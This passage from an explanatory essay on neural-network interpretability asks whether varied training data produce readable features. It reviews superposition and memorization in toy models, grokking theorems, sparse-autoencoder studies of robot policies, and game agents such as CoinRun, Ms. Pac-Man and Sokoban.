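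A separate experiment also suggests that lack of variety was not the main reason for the poor distance estimates. Filan trained networks on 900,000 or 9 million pictures of six randomly placed dots, two in each of three colors, to predict the average distance between dots of the same color. Even with so many different arrangements, when Filan tried to recover the individual distances from the activations, the error was still about half that of always guessing the average.

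These networks are therefore weak evidence against the "if" half, at least for features that detect objects. A better test would look for coin and agent detectors using the method that worked on the CoinRun agent. Retraining the networks on plays with the coin in varied places would also help, so that the agent reaches it from different directions and away from the wall.

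## Why might a memorizing network be harder to read?

A network that memorizes may have features for particular training examples instead of features for things like coins and enemies. Anyone who looks for a coin feature in such a network will find a jumble, even if the network stores its examples in an orderly way. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found this pattern in a network whose hidden layer was small enough to plot in two dimensions. Their explanation relies on superposition, which lets a layer represent more features than it has dimensions.

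### More features than dimensions

A layer with 32 channels has room for only 32 directions at right angles to each other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can represent more features than that if the directions overlap. They trained a network to squeeze a list of numbers x, one per feature, into a smaller hidden layer h, and then to rebuild the list:

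h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature in the hidden layer. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction, adding b shifts each result by a fixed amount, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

When a network has two hidden dimensions for five features and the features are nearly always active, it represents only the two most important ones, giving each its own dimension. When the features are sparse, meaning they are usually zero, it represents all five, in directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

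Some arithmetic shows how five numbers can fit into two. Suppose the five feature directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so neighbors are 72° apart. Each direction has a squared length of 1.447, and every entry of b is −0.447. If feature 1 is 1 and the rest are zero, Wᵀh is 1.447 for feature 1, 0.447 for its two neighbors and −1.171 for the other two. Adding b and setting negative numbers to zero gives exactly 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others.

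The trick fails when several features are active at once. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, the same arithmetic gives 0 for both of them and 0.447 for feature 2, which lies between them and was inactive. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It happens less often when features are rarely active, so superposition works best for sparse features.

Superposition is one explanation for channels that mix unrelated things, such as the unit in *Zoom In* that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the pentagon, most feature directions lie at an angle to both channels, so each channel responds to several features.

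### Storing examples instead of features

Elhage's team gave their networks an unlimited supply of data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on fixed numbers of examples to study what happens inside it when it memorizes. They did this partly because language models can recite some texts word for word. Using a separate neuron for each text would be very wasteful, but a model recites only one text at a time, so directions for different texts could overlap without interfering. They also mention earlier hints of a link between overfitting and interpretable features.

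Each of their examples was a list of 10,000 features. Each feature was absent with probability 0.999 and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1, so a typical example had about ten active features. The researchers rescaled each example so that its squared values summed to 1, which makes memorization easier. They trained networks with two hidden dimensions on T examples, with a small penalty on large weights. Each of the 50,000 updates used the whole training set.

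When T, the number of training examples, was small, the directions of the 10,000 features formed a messy scatter, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example. The network had learned data-point features, directions that each stand for one training example. A generalizing feature stands for a property that many examples share, including unseen ones.

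This scatter is expected in a network of this kind. With 100 examples, each feature appears 0.1 times on average, so about 90% of the features never appear in training, and nearly all the others appear once. In the simplest memorizing solution, a feature that appears once points toward the corner of its example, with a length that depends on how active it was there. About ten features therefore point to each corner, and all they have in common is that they once appeared together. Someone who tried to label that direction by looking for a shared property would fail, although "training example 37" would be an accurate label.

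The polygon can have many more corners than the pentagon because the network only has to represent one example at a time. No value is negative, so two examples are at right angles exactly when no feature is active in both. Henighan and colleagues point out that, with unlimited numerical precision, the network could memorize any number of such examples. But the corners get closer together as T grows, and telling them apart requires longer vectors, which the penalty on large weights discourages. By the same arithmetic as before, rebuilding the examples exactly requires a squared length of 1.447 for five examples and about 507 for 100.

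To follow the change from examples to features without judging pictures by eye, the researchers measured how much of the hidden layer each example has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the hidden vector of example i, ĥᵢ is that vector rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all training examples, including i. An example at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Two examples with identical hidden vectors each have a dimensionality of 1/2 if no other example has a component along that direction. For a pentagon whose corners are at distance 1 from the center, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so each corner has a dimensionality of 0.4. The five examples share two dimensions equally, and in general, for a regular polygon with T corners, the dimensionality of each is 2/T.

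Replacing the hidden vectors with the columns of W gives the dimensionality of the features. Comparing the two sets of numbers shows whether a network uses its hidden dimensions to represent examples or features, even when there are too many to plot.

### What happens as the data grow

Henighan and colleagues found three regimes. With few training examples, each example had a dimensionality close to 2/T, where T is the number of examples, and the features had very low dimensionality. With many examples, five of the features had high dimensionality and formed a pentagon. Between these extremes, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear pattern.

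The network trained on many examples is easy to read, but it represents only five features and little of the other 9,995. About 99.5% of examples contain none of those five. Clean generalizing features therefore don't guarantee good performance.

The test loss, the error on new examples, rose in the middle regime before it fell. This is double descent again, but here from adding data instead of enlarging the network. It also occurs in ordinary linear regression, where test loss peaks when there are about as many examples as adjustable parameters. The model can then only just fit the training data, often by using extreme parameter values that work badly on new data.

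In the original experiment the bump was small. The loss in the middle regime was about 1.01, while a network that always returned zeros would have a loss of exactly 1, because every example has a squared length of 1. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn reported repeating the experiment and finding the same three regimes, but with losses as high as 5,000. Neither Jermyn nor Henighan's team could explain the difference. In networks with four hidden dimensions, longer training made the bump larger, and a heavy enough penalty on large weights removed it.

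Marius Hobbhahn replicated most of the findings with 1,000 features instead of 10,000, each absent with probability 0.99. Hobbhahn also found double descent with other measures of error and after adding a ReLU between the layers. The pattern is therefore less likely to depend on one setup, although all of these networks are tiny.

Double descent is also why Hilton's team thought that big enough models might not need diverse data. Henighan and colleagues found bumps in test loss when they widened the hidden layer and kept the number of examples fixed. But a lower test loss in a wider network doesn't show that it has switched from storing examples to storing features, so it is still unclear whether big enough models can do without diverse data.

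### How often a feature has to appear

Jermyn also asked what determines the size of training set at which generalizing features appear. Henighan's team suggested that the network might run out of room for data points because of the penalty on large weights, or that each feature might have to appear several times, in different combinations, before the network can tell it apart from the features around it.

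Jermyn tried several penalties, and the transition stayed where it was, which is evidence against the first answer. To test the second, Jermyn varied how often features were active. The curves lined up when plotted against the average number of times each feature appeared in the training set, with generalizing features emerging after about ten appearances.

In the original setup, a feature appears in one example in 1,000, so it should appear about ten times in 10,000 examples. That number is between the 5,000 examples at which Henighan's networks began to generalize and the 20,000 in Jermyn's replication. In Hobbhahn's version, features were ten times as frequent, and the transition to generalizing came with a training set a tenth of the size.

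| Training examples | Average appearances of each feature | What happens at about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | Middle regime begins in Jermyn's replication |
| 700 | 0.7 | Middle regime begins in the original experiment |
| 5,000 | 5 | Generalizing features appear in the original experiment |
| 10,000 | 10 | Generalizing features should appear by Jermyn's rule |
| 20,000 | 20 | Generalizing features appear in Jermyn's replication |
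| 500,000 | 500 | Generalizing features become the best fit to the training data |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, a set of preliminary notes. In it, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan returned to the middle regime, which they had worried might be a counterexample to the idea that networks represent features as directions. After training networks with a range of learning rates, they concluded that the regime was largely an artifact, because finding a good solution in only two dimensions is hard and the earlier networks had got stuck on worse ones. Anthropic doesn't expect this problem to be nearly as common in more realistic networks.

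The update also changes how to read Jermyn's rule. Memorizing gives the lowest training error for training sets of up to about 500,000 examples, the size at which each feature appears 500 times. Ten appearances were apparently enough for ordinary training to find generalizing features, but not enough for those features to fit the data best. Between about 10,000 and 500,000 examples, the networks generalized because training did not find a memorizing solution that fit better. The kind of feature a network learns can therefore depend on the training procedure as well as the data.

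Memorization also changes over this range. Up to about 1,000 examples, the best solution stores each example separately. Any two examples have only about a 1% chance of sharing a feature, but with 1,000 examples, each one overlaps with about ten others. Because of these overlaps, the network can't store every example exactly, so it gradually starts to store clusters of examples that share features. A direction for a cluster falls between a pure data-point feature and a fully general one.

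Jermyn's rule also held less well in networks with more hidden dimensions. The curves for different frequencies lined up less closely there, so something besides the number of appearances probably matters too.

### Examples that repeat

In Jermyn's main tests, each new example paired a feature with about ten others at random. Features that appeared more often therefore also appeared in more combinations, so those tests can't show whether the network needed repetition or variety. Another of Jermyn's experiments comes closer to separating the two by repeating examples in the training set, which makes their features appear more often without adding new combinations.

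Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. With that many examples, the network would normally learn five generalizing features arranged in a pentagon. It learned four and used the fifth corner for the repeated example. When there were more than five repeated examples, it stored five of them and learned no generalizing features. Repeating an example only two or three times had no such effect.

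A rough calculation explains where the boundary lies. Let N be the number of features and 1 − S the probability that a feature is active. Learning a feature helps in every example that contains it, which is T(1 − S) examples. Memorizing an example that appears R times helps with all of its N(1 − S) active features each time, or RN(1 − S) in total. Memorizing is the better use of space when the second number is larger, which simplifies to

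R > T/N

With 30,000 examples and 10,000 features, a feature appears 30 times. An example with ten active features that occurs three times also accounts for 30 appearances, so the two balance at three repeats. At five repeats, the example accounts for 50 appearances, more than the feature does. This calculation leaves out constant factors. In Jermyn's data, the boundary followed 0.4 × T/N when T/N was large, and networks needed more than T/N repeats when it was small.

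These experiments show that one network can have both kinds of feature in the same layer. Some networks near the boundary memorized a repeated example and later dropped it. Others, trained on 10,000 examples without repeats, briefly learned generalizing features and then lost them. A network examined at the end of training may therefore have had more readable features earlier.

### Is storing examples a mistake?

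In an online discussion of the paper, one reader doubted that the small-data networks were really failing to generalize. The training data can be described as combinations of N sparse features, or as T sparse features that are each active in exactly one example. When T is smaller than N, the second description explains the data equally well with fewer features. The researchers know that the first is correct because they wrote the program that generated the data, but the network is trained only on the examples, which don't show which description is correct.

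One of the paper's authors replied that only the networks with generalizing features did better than chance on new examples. But the author agreed that storing data points is a very reasonable hypothesis for a network when examples are few, and that the answer depends on what natural data are like. The author guessed that language contains a huge number of very rare features, such as particular people, restaurants or street intersections, many of which probably occur less than once in 10 million words or word fragments. If so, even a vast collection of text would be a small data set for those features.

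The reader's argument seems right for the smallest training sets. If 90% of the features never appear, no training method could learn them, and the few that do appear come in fixed groups that nothing in the data can separate. This supports the "only if" half of the diversity hypothesis, because without enough variety the data contain no evidence favoring the general features over the memorized ones.

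A person who has the training set can describe each direction in the memorizing network briefly and accurately, so memorized features could count as interpretable. But the network lacks features that a person can describe without the training set, and the diversity hypothesis is more convincing if it refers only to those.

But memorizing networks may not stay this simple at larger sizes. Hobbhahn could read the stored examples directly from the weights of the simplest networks, but found this much harder in even slightly more complicated ones, and suspected that some memorization would always be messy.

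### A theorem about missing variety

*Toy Models of Superposition* and its successor rely on experiments, but there are also proofs for one family of tasks. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, studies networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two items into a third. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training data and only much later generalizes, meaning it starts to do well on new cases.

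The simplest of these tasks is addition on a clock with M hours, where 8 + 7 = 3 if M is 12. There are M² possible pairs of numbers, and the network trains on n of them. Tian shows that, at one stage of training, each hidden unit adjusts its weights w independently of the others so as to increase

E(w) = ½‖Ỹᵀσ(Xw)‖²

The rows of X are the training pairs, σ(Xw) is the unit's activity on each pair, and Ỹ contains the right answers with their average subtracted. The expression is large when the unit's activity varies along with the answer. The peaks of the expression are the features the unit can learn.

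When the network trains on all M² pairs and its units square their inputs, every peak is a wave, meaning that the unit's weights rise and fall at a single frequency around the clock. Such features apply to every pair, and the network needs few units to represent them. For M = 127, Tian's construction needs 252 units, whereas a network with one unit for each pair would need 16,129.

Tian then proves how many randomly chosen pairs are enough to keep these peaks in place. For clock addition, the peaks survive with probability at least 1 − δ if n is at least some constant times

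M log(M/δ)

Dividing by M² gives the share of all pairs that the network has to train on, which shrinks roughly as (log M)/M. Without the constant and δ, the share is 14% for M = 23 and 4% for M = 127. In Tian's experiments, the boundary between memorization and generalization followed the formula's prediction, though the constant has to be estimated from the data.

The number of times each hour appears in the first position, found by dividing by M only once, has to grow with log(M/δ). This resembles Jermyn's result, in which each item also has to appear a modest number of times. As in Jermyn's main tests, an item usually has a new partner each time it appears.

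Another of Tian's theorems covers the case without that variety, where the network only sees pairs with the same answer. On a 12-hour clock with the answer 3, for example, 8 always comes with 7, and 5 always comes with 10. The only peaks left are then memorized ones, each of which is either a single pair or a weighted mixture of pairs, depending on the type of unit. The theorem depends only on each pair's share of the training data, so repeating the same data would not change the result.

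This is the clearest theoretical support for the "only if" half of the hypothesis, but the case is extreme. If the answer is always 3, the network can succeed without using the numbers, so it unsurprisingly doesn't learn to add. By contrast, CoinRun with 100 levels still has many situations that require different actions.

Between the two extremes, general and memorized peaks can coexist. With 3,225 of the 16,129 pairs for M = 127, small learning rates led to waves and a larger one led to memorization, so the same data can produce either kind of feature, as in Anthropic's update. Tian also uses the theory to explain why a network that generalizes can go back to memorizing if it continues training on a smaller dataset.

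### What this could mean for CoinRun

The toy model may explain why the 100-level agent's features are hard to read, but nobody has tested this on CoinRun. The agent may have directions for particular scenes in its training levels, and these directions may overlap. A single channel would then respond to several unrelated scenes. The factorization that Hilton's team used mostly picked out single channels, so each "feature" would look like a mixture of unrelated scenes.

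Jermyn's figure of ten appearances can't explain why interpretability rose mainly between 1,000 and 10,000 levels. If the 100-level agents trained for roughly 20 million attempts, as Hilton and colleagues' main agent did, they played each level about 200,000 times and encountered coins, buzzsaws and enemies many times. Even counting each level once, 100 levels contain 100 coins, which is already well above ten.

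Variety of combinations is a better candidate. In a fixed level, a given buzzsaw always has the same walls, boxes and background around it, just as the number 8 always comes with 7 in Tian's theorem. With more levels, buzzsaws appear in new surroundings and similar scenery appears at different distances from the coin, so the scenery is a worse guide to how much of the level remains.

Jermyn's calculation about repeated examples can be adapted to this case. Suppose that an agent makes E attempts, divided equally among L levels. A feature for a scene in one level is useful in E/L attempts. A buzzsaw feature is useful in pE attempts, where p is the share of levels that contain buzzsaws. If the two features reduce the error by a and b each time they are useful, the scene feature is worth more when

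a/L > pb, or L < a/(pb)

Adding levels would favor the buzzsaw feature, but playing the same levels for longer would not, because the number of attempts cancels out. If half the levels contain buzzsaws, the scene feature has to be 50 times as useful on each occasion to outweigh the buzzsaw feature at 100 levels, and 5,000 times as useful at 10,000. A 50-fold difference is quite possible for the value function, because detecting a buzzsaw did little to improve the estimates of agents that almost never died on their training levels.

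This calculation assumes that the features compete for limited space and that each helps independently. It also ignores differences between the toy network and the agent. The toy network has to reconstruct its whole input, whereas the agent can discard whatever doesn't affect its value estimate or its actions. Each position in layer 2b depends on only a small patch of the image, so its data points would be pieces of scenery rather than whole levels. Successive frames are also nearly identical, so a direction for a stretch of one level, similar to the clusters in the 2023 update, might be more realistic than a direction for a single frame.

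Olah has tried a way of looking for memorized examples that might help here. In a comment published with Henighan's paper, Olah examined a network with 512 hidden units that had learned to recognize handwritten digits. In a real network, a memorized example probably activates some general features as well, so Olah searched for whichever direction v best singles out a given example:

Dᵢ* = the largest value, over all v, of (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²

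Most examples had similar values, but a few had values almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be strange-looking digits. Olah was tempted to conclude that the network had memorized them, but called the evidence far from conclusive. Hobbhahn got similar results and found that the measure also reflected the toy networks' change from memorization to generalization, although it could be tricky to compute correctly.

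Researchers could apply the same measure to the CoinRun agents whose weights Hilton's team published. If the explanation is right, some scenes from the training levels should have unusually high values in the 100-level agents, and the corresponding scenes should stand out less in agents trained on 100,000 levels. The sample would have to include each scene only once. Otherwise, many nearly identical frames would share a direction, and each would get a low value even if the agent had memorized the scene.

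## Do later game and robot agents show the same pattern?

In a 2026 study of robot models, the model trained on more varied data had about four times the other model's share of general features. This fits the diversity hypothesis, but the two datasets differed in much more than variety, and people could also interpret most of the features in the model trained on less varied data. Later studies of game agents have found interpretable features after both narrow and varied training. None changed the variety while keeping the game the same, so they cannot test the hypothesis.

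### How sparse autoencoders find features

Most of these studies look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units. A common version works in two steps:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x))

x′ = W_dec z

x is a rescaled activation vector from the network under study. Multiplying it by W_enc gives one number per unit. TopK sets all but the k largest numbers to zero, and ReLU then sets any remaining negative ones to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one unit, so x′ is a weighted sum of at most k directions. Training adjusts both matrices to bring x′ as close to x as possible. The limit on active units favors separate directions for things that occur separately, such as coins and buzzsaws.

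This also helps with superposition, as in the pentagon of five features from *Toy Models of Superposition*. If the activation has length 1 and lies along feature 1, its dot products with the five feature directions are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. With k = 1, TopK keeps only the first, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. NMF could not do this because some of the coordinates are negative.

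The share of SAE features that are interpretable is also not comparable with the CoinRun interpretability scores. Hilton's team factorized attributions, which picked out the features that moved the value function most. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, so its features may have little effect on behavior. It also produces thousands of features, whereas Hilton's raters judged eight per agent.

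### General and memorized features in robot models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (2026), Swann, McGranahan and colleagues studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The main model they studied, π0.5, joins a network for images and language to a smaller one that produces the movements. The model's developers had published two versions, each fine-tuned (trained further) on a different dataset.

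One dataset, LIBERO, contains 1,693 simulated episodes of 40 tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many tasks share a scene, so there are only about 20 visual settings. The other, DROID, contains about 75,000 episodes recorded with real robot arms in many places. Swann's team analyzed a random sample of 2,000 DROID episodes, which had 1,545 different instructions.

At each timestep, they averaged the activations over all image and text positions, which gave one vector per layer. They then trained SAEs on these vectors and described each feature by four statistics:

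- Episode coverage is the share of episodes in which the feature is active at least once.
- Mean onset count is how many times the feature switches on per episode, averaged over the episodes in which it is active.
- Mean activation magnitude is the feature's peak activation in an episode, averaged over the same episodes.
- Relative run length is how long the feature stays on each time, as a share of the episode.

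A general feature for grasping should switch on briefly at each grasp, in many episodes. One LIBERO feature switched on at each grasp and each placement, so twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. A memorized feature typically stays on through most of one episode, or a few episodes with the same scene. It resembles the data-point features in Henighan's toy networks. Features in real models can also fall between general and memorized. One DROID feature responded most strongly to grasping chess pieces in a particular office, and more weakly to chess boards elsewhere.

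For each dataset, the researchers labeled 15 general and 15 memorized features by hand, leaving out ambiguous ones. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the four statistics into a probability that a feature is general. When they held out each labeled feature in turn, the LIBERO classifier classified all 30 correctly and the DROID classifier 29. They then applied the classifiers to every active feature. They also judged by hand whether 20 random features from each of two layers were interpretable.

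| Model and dataset | Tasks analyzed | Active features | General | Share general | Interpretable, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 40 | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% | 34 |
| π0.5, DROID | 1,545 | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% | 31 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 10 | 9,389 | 42 | 0.4% | 30 |

The π0.5 counts cover four layers of the image and language network, and the OpenVLA counts cover five layers. Swann and colleagues conclude that small datasets produce far fewer general features than large, diverse ones. The OpenVLA row adds little support for this, because that model has a different design. The study also gives two different accounts of which part of LIBERO was used to fine-tune OpenVLA.

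### Does the difference come from variety?

The two π0.5 versions share a design, so they make the better comparison. But each has its own classifier, and the two classifiers apply different standards. A feature counts as general if its sum is above zero:

LIBERO: −4.20 + 1.89 × onsets + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × magnitude − 0.36 × run length

DROID: −1.78 + 0.74 × onsets + 2.36 × coverage + 0.35 × magnitude − 1.04 × run length

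One LIBERO feature is active once near the start of 73% of episodes, whatever the task. It probably represents the robot's starting position, and Swann's team consider it general. Applied to the feature's published statistics, the LIBERO formula gives −1.02, or a 27% probability of being general, while the DROID formula gives 0.57, or 64%. So the same feature would count as memorized in one model and general in the other.

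Under the LIBERO formula, a feature that switches on only once per episode scores below zero, even if it does so in every episode, unless its activation is unusually strong. Under the DROID formula, a brief, weak activation in about 44% of episodes is enough to pass. Running both classifiers on both models would show how much of the fourfold difference remains.

Coverage is another problem because it depends on what a dataset contains. In LIBERO, 27% of the episodes come from one part whose tasks all share a single scene. A feature for that scene would have higher coverage than a DROID feature for grasping lids, which works for metal, glass, paper and plastic lids but is active in only 23% of episodes. The classifier labeled the lid feature memorized. This bias works against DROID, so the true difference could also be larger than reported.

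The hand labels are not an independent check on the classifiers, because Swann's team consulted the activation statistics when assigning the labels. The classifiers therefore partly reproduce the labelers' own rule. Their high accuracy on 30 clear cases is also weak evidence that they are accurate on the thousands of features in between.

The datasets differ in many ways besides variety. DROID has over 40 times as many episodes as LIBERO, and they come from real cameras instead of a simulator. Its episodes are also longer, averaging 284 timesteps compared with 162, which gives features more chances to switch on repeatedly. The commands differ too, since the DROID model controls the arm's joints and the LIBERO model controls the position of its gripper.

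### Who is memorizing?

Some of the memorization may come from the SAEs. Each SAE for layer 5 of π0.5 had 2,048 units and was trained on 1,693 or 2,000 episodes. Successive frames in an episode are similar, so an SAE could reconstruct the activations efficiently by using one unit for each episode, even if the robot model had not memorized anything.

Swann's team trained several SAEs from different random starting points, and the most active features in an example episode reappeared consistently, which shows that the features reflect real patterns in the activations. But a scene that looks different from all the others would produce a distinctive pattern in almost any network. This concern is serious because SAEs can find features that people can describe even in networks with random weights. Training an SAE on episodes that the robot model had never seen would test it directly. If that SAE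 also contained mostly episode-specific features, those features could not be evidence that the robot model had memorized episodes.

The amount of data used to train the SAEs also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs for language models trained on between 5 million and 500 million activation vectors. SAEs trained on much less data often reconstructed the activations nearly as well, but different SAEs agreed more on individual features as the data increased. Swann's team had about 273,000 vectors per layer for LIBERO and 567,000 for DROID, both far below 5 million. More varied training data also often improved the language-model SAEs' automatic interpretability scores. DROID could therefore have given better features partly because it was better data for training the SAE.

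The samples also covered different shares of the fine-tuning data, all of it for LIBERO but less than 3% for DROID. If the DROID model had directions for particular episodes in the rest, the SAE would have had little chance of finding them.

Changes in training can also affect how general features are when the dataset stays the same. Swann's team examined DROID versions of π0.5 after different amounts of fine-tuning. With more training, features tended to cover fewer episodes and stay active longer. Features' median probability of being general fell from 0.190 after 10,000 steps to 0.181 after 90,000. In a version with knowledge insulation, a technique that protects the image and language network from being overwritten during fine-tuning, the median was 0.206. These differences are small, and Swann's team say they only weakly support using the statistics to track generalization.

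Both versions of π0.5 had also learned from over 10,000 hours of varied robot data before fine-tuning. The diversity hypothesis does not specify how it applies to models trained in several stages. If varied data early in training were enough to produce general features, the LIBERO version should also have had many of them, unless fine-tuning had removed them.

### Memorized features that people can interpret

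The hand-judged samples are a problem for the "only if" half of the hypothesis. About 85% of the sampled features in the LIBERO model were interpretable, compared with 78% in the DROID model, which had more varied training. With 40 features from each model, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the samples show no sign that more varied training made features more interpretable.

Swann's team call a feature interpretable if its activity consistently matches an identifiable event or visual state. A feature that follows one kitchen scene qualifies, because a person can identify the scene. Since few LIBERO features were general, most of the interpretable ones must have been memorized. By this definition, interpretable features are common even when training is not very varied, which contradicts the hypothesis as worded.

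Hilton's raters used a stricter standard, because they expected background objects to have no effect on the value. They would probably have given a low score to a feature specific to one kitchen scene. The two studies could therefore have consistent findings about what is in the networks and differ only in what they call interpretable.

If the hypothesis refers only to features that a person can describe without the training set, the robot study supports it, provided that the difference in general features would remain if the problems with the comparison were fixed. But this version of the hypothesis adds little to the claim that varied training produces general features, unless general features are also easier to understand in another way, for example if their labels predict behavior better.

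### Do the robot features control behavior?

Swann's team tested two general features from the LIBERO model by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the robot acts. One feature was normally active when the gripper was lined up above an object. When the team added it, the simulated robot hovered over the object without picking it up. The other was normally active while the robot carried an object to its destination. When the team added that feature, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, once pushing a basket out of the way.

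The results matched the labels in the three tasks tried for each feature. But steering with many other clearly labeled features had weak or unpredictable effects. Steering with memorized features sometimes pushed the robot in a certain direction and sometimes appeared to make it replay a memorized movement.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) point out a limit of steering with single features in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. Objects usually appear in the same locations in the training data, so a feature that appears to represent an object could represent its location instead. A "carry to the destination" feature might only represent "move to this part of the table". The coin and the end wall in CoinRun create the same ambiguity.

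Grant and colleagues instead recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them while it attempted another in a different scene. With π0.5, the robot then followed the path from the first task 99.6% of the time, compared with 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T N1.5. They take this as evidence that the models replay movements tied to fixed coordinates.

The π0.5 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the current scene could hardly affect the output once the researchers intervened. They replaced the activations in the last two layers of the network that produces the movements, at every position that represents an action. Even a robot that had located the first object correctly would repeat its old path if they kept inserting the old activations.

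Behavioral tests give better evidence of memorization. Grant and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which π0.5, which normally completes about 90% of LIBERO tasks, succeeded at most 38% of the time after small changes to object positions. Two other models failed completely. Similarly, the CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels almost never failed on familiar levels but did poorly on new ones.

### The same statistics on seven robot policies

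The closest thing to a replication is *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, June 2026), which applied Swann's four statistics to seven robot policies and added three that measure how well a feature predicts later states or actions. Its classifier labeled features as memorized, reactive or predictive. Reactive features describe the present situation across many episodes, and predictive features carry information about what comes next. The table shows each policy's success on LIBERO and the percentage of memorized features in two parts of the policy.

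| Policy | Success on LIBERO (%) | Memorized, visual features (%) | Memorized, action features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 98.0 | 83.7 | 84.9 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.0 | 10.3 | 30.1 |
| FastWAM | 95.3 | 25.2 | 75.9 |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.1 | 76.0 | 2.2 |
| π0 | 66.9 | 67.4 | 52.3 |
| π0.5 | 96.6 | 64.1 | 44.4 |
| X-VLA | 95.8 | 99.4 | 36.5 |

Mai's team classified 64% of π0.5's visual features as memorized, compared with 97% in Swann's LIBERO count. They used a different layer, a larger SAE and their own labels, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But if such choices can move the figure by 33 percentage points, an 8-point difference between LIBERO and DROID is hard to interpret, especially with two different classifiers.

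The model's design also seems to matter a great deal. In X-VLA, nearly all the visual features were memorized, but only about a third of the action features were. LingBot-VA, which predicts future images before choosing its actions, had the smallest share of memorized visual features. Its published version covered only one part of LIBERO, with ten tasks, so it should have had one of the largest shares if the variety of fine-tuning tasks were the main influence.

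Mai and colleagues describe their labels as weak and their evidence as correlational. They compared policies that differed in design and earlier training, rather than training the same policy on more and less varied data. Their study therefore cannot confirm or refute the pattern Swann's team reported. More recent work addresses other questions. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sorts SAE features by whether they accompany successful episodes or a certain kind of failure, not by how general they are.

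### Ms. Pac-Man

Game agents are simpler than robot models, and the variety in their training is easier to describe. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, trained 24 agents to play the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Each agent was a deep Q network, which estimates the future reward of each possible action and normally takes the one with the highest estimate.

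No program generated new levels. The ghosts are hard to predict, but their movements depend entirely on what the player does, so an agent could learn a fixed sequence of moves. To prevent this, DuPlessie made the game repeat the previous action 25% of the time during training and choose a random action up to 15% of the time, falling to about 4%. This varied the situations the agent faced but did not change the maze or the rules.

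DuPlessie then trained an SAE with 2,048 units on a 512-unit layer of each agent. Between 70% and 85% of the SAE units were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 2,500 games. DuPlessie judged that most of the units that activated moderately often were interpretable, though a large minority were not.

The best example was a feature active in 8% of frames, most strongly when the player was leaving the bottom right corner after collecting a power-up. It made moves down or to the right, where few points were left, less likely. Another feature usually accompanied moves toward a power-up in the top right corner, but sometimes it helped the player catch a ghost. A shortage of units can't explain why this feature had two meanings, since most units were unused.

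These results qualify Olah's earlier impression that Atari agents largely lack meaningful features. But the clearest feature is tied to one corner of the maze and might be useless in a different maze. People can interpret it because they know the maze, much as they can interpret a memorized feature in a robot model if they know the episode.

The number of dead units is not a good proxy for interpretability. DuPlessie found that the best agents tended to have a moderate number of live features, while agents with very few or very many scored worse. This pattern explained about a third of the variation in scores. All 24 agents had the same kind of training, so comparing them can't show the effect of training variety.

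### Sokoban

A Sokoban agent is an example of the opposite, with highly varied training and very readable features. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 900,000 procedurally generated puzzles. The network has three layers with 32 channels each. It applies them three times before every move and carries information from one move to the next.

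Single channels identified the positions of targets about as well as SAE features did, and they predicted upcoming moves better on average. The comparison used F1 scores, which combine how often a feature is right when active with how many of the relevant cases it detects. For the positions of targets, the best channel scored 97.8 and the best SAE feature 98.0. For an upcoming move to the left, the channel scored 85.1 and the SAE feature 76.2. Across the four directions of movement, the channels scored an average of 5.9 points higher.

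In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the same agent, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels and could label 75. Most of these represent plans. For example, a channel may be active at each square from which the agent will later push a box to the right. They found no clear pattern in the other 21 channels.

They also tested the labels by changing the network. Erasing the information carried over in 37 randomly chosen planning channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 41%. Erasing it in the 37 remaining channels, which had other labels or none, reduced the share by 10.5%. By changing the activations of channels for box and agent movements, they made the agent take a different action of their choosing in 88% of cases. Simpler automatic labeling gave similar results for four more networks trained from different random starting points.

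This is some of the best evidence of readable features in any game agent. It fits the "if" half of the hypothesis, but fits the claim about levels of abstraction less easily. Hilton's team suggested that the late layers of their CoinRun agent were hard to read because the game's rules never change. Sokoban's rules never change either, yet Taufeeque and colleagues could read part of them directly from the Sokoban network's weights. Some weights extend a planned path by one square in the direction of movement, and others stop it at walls.

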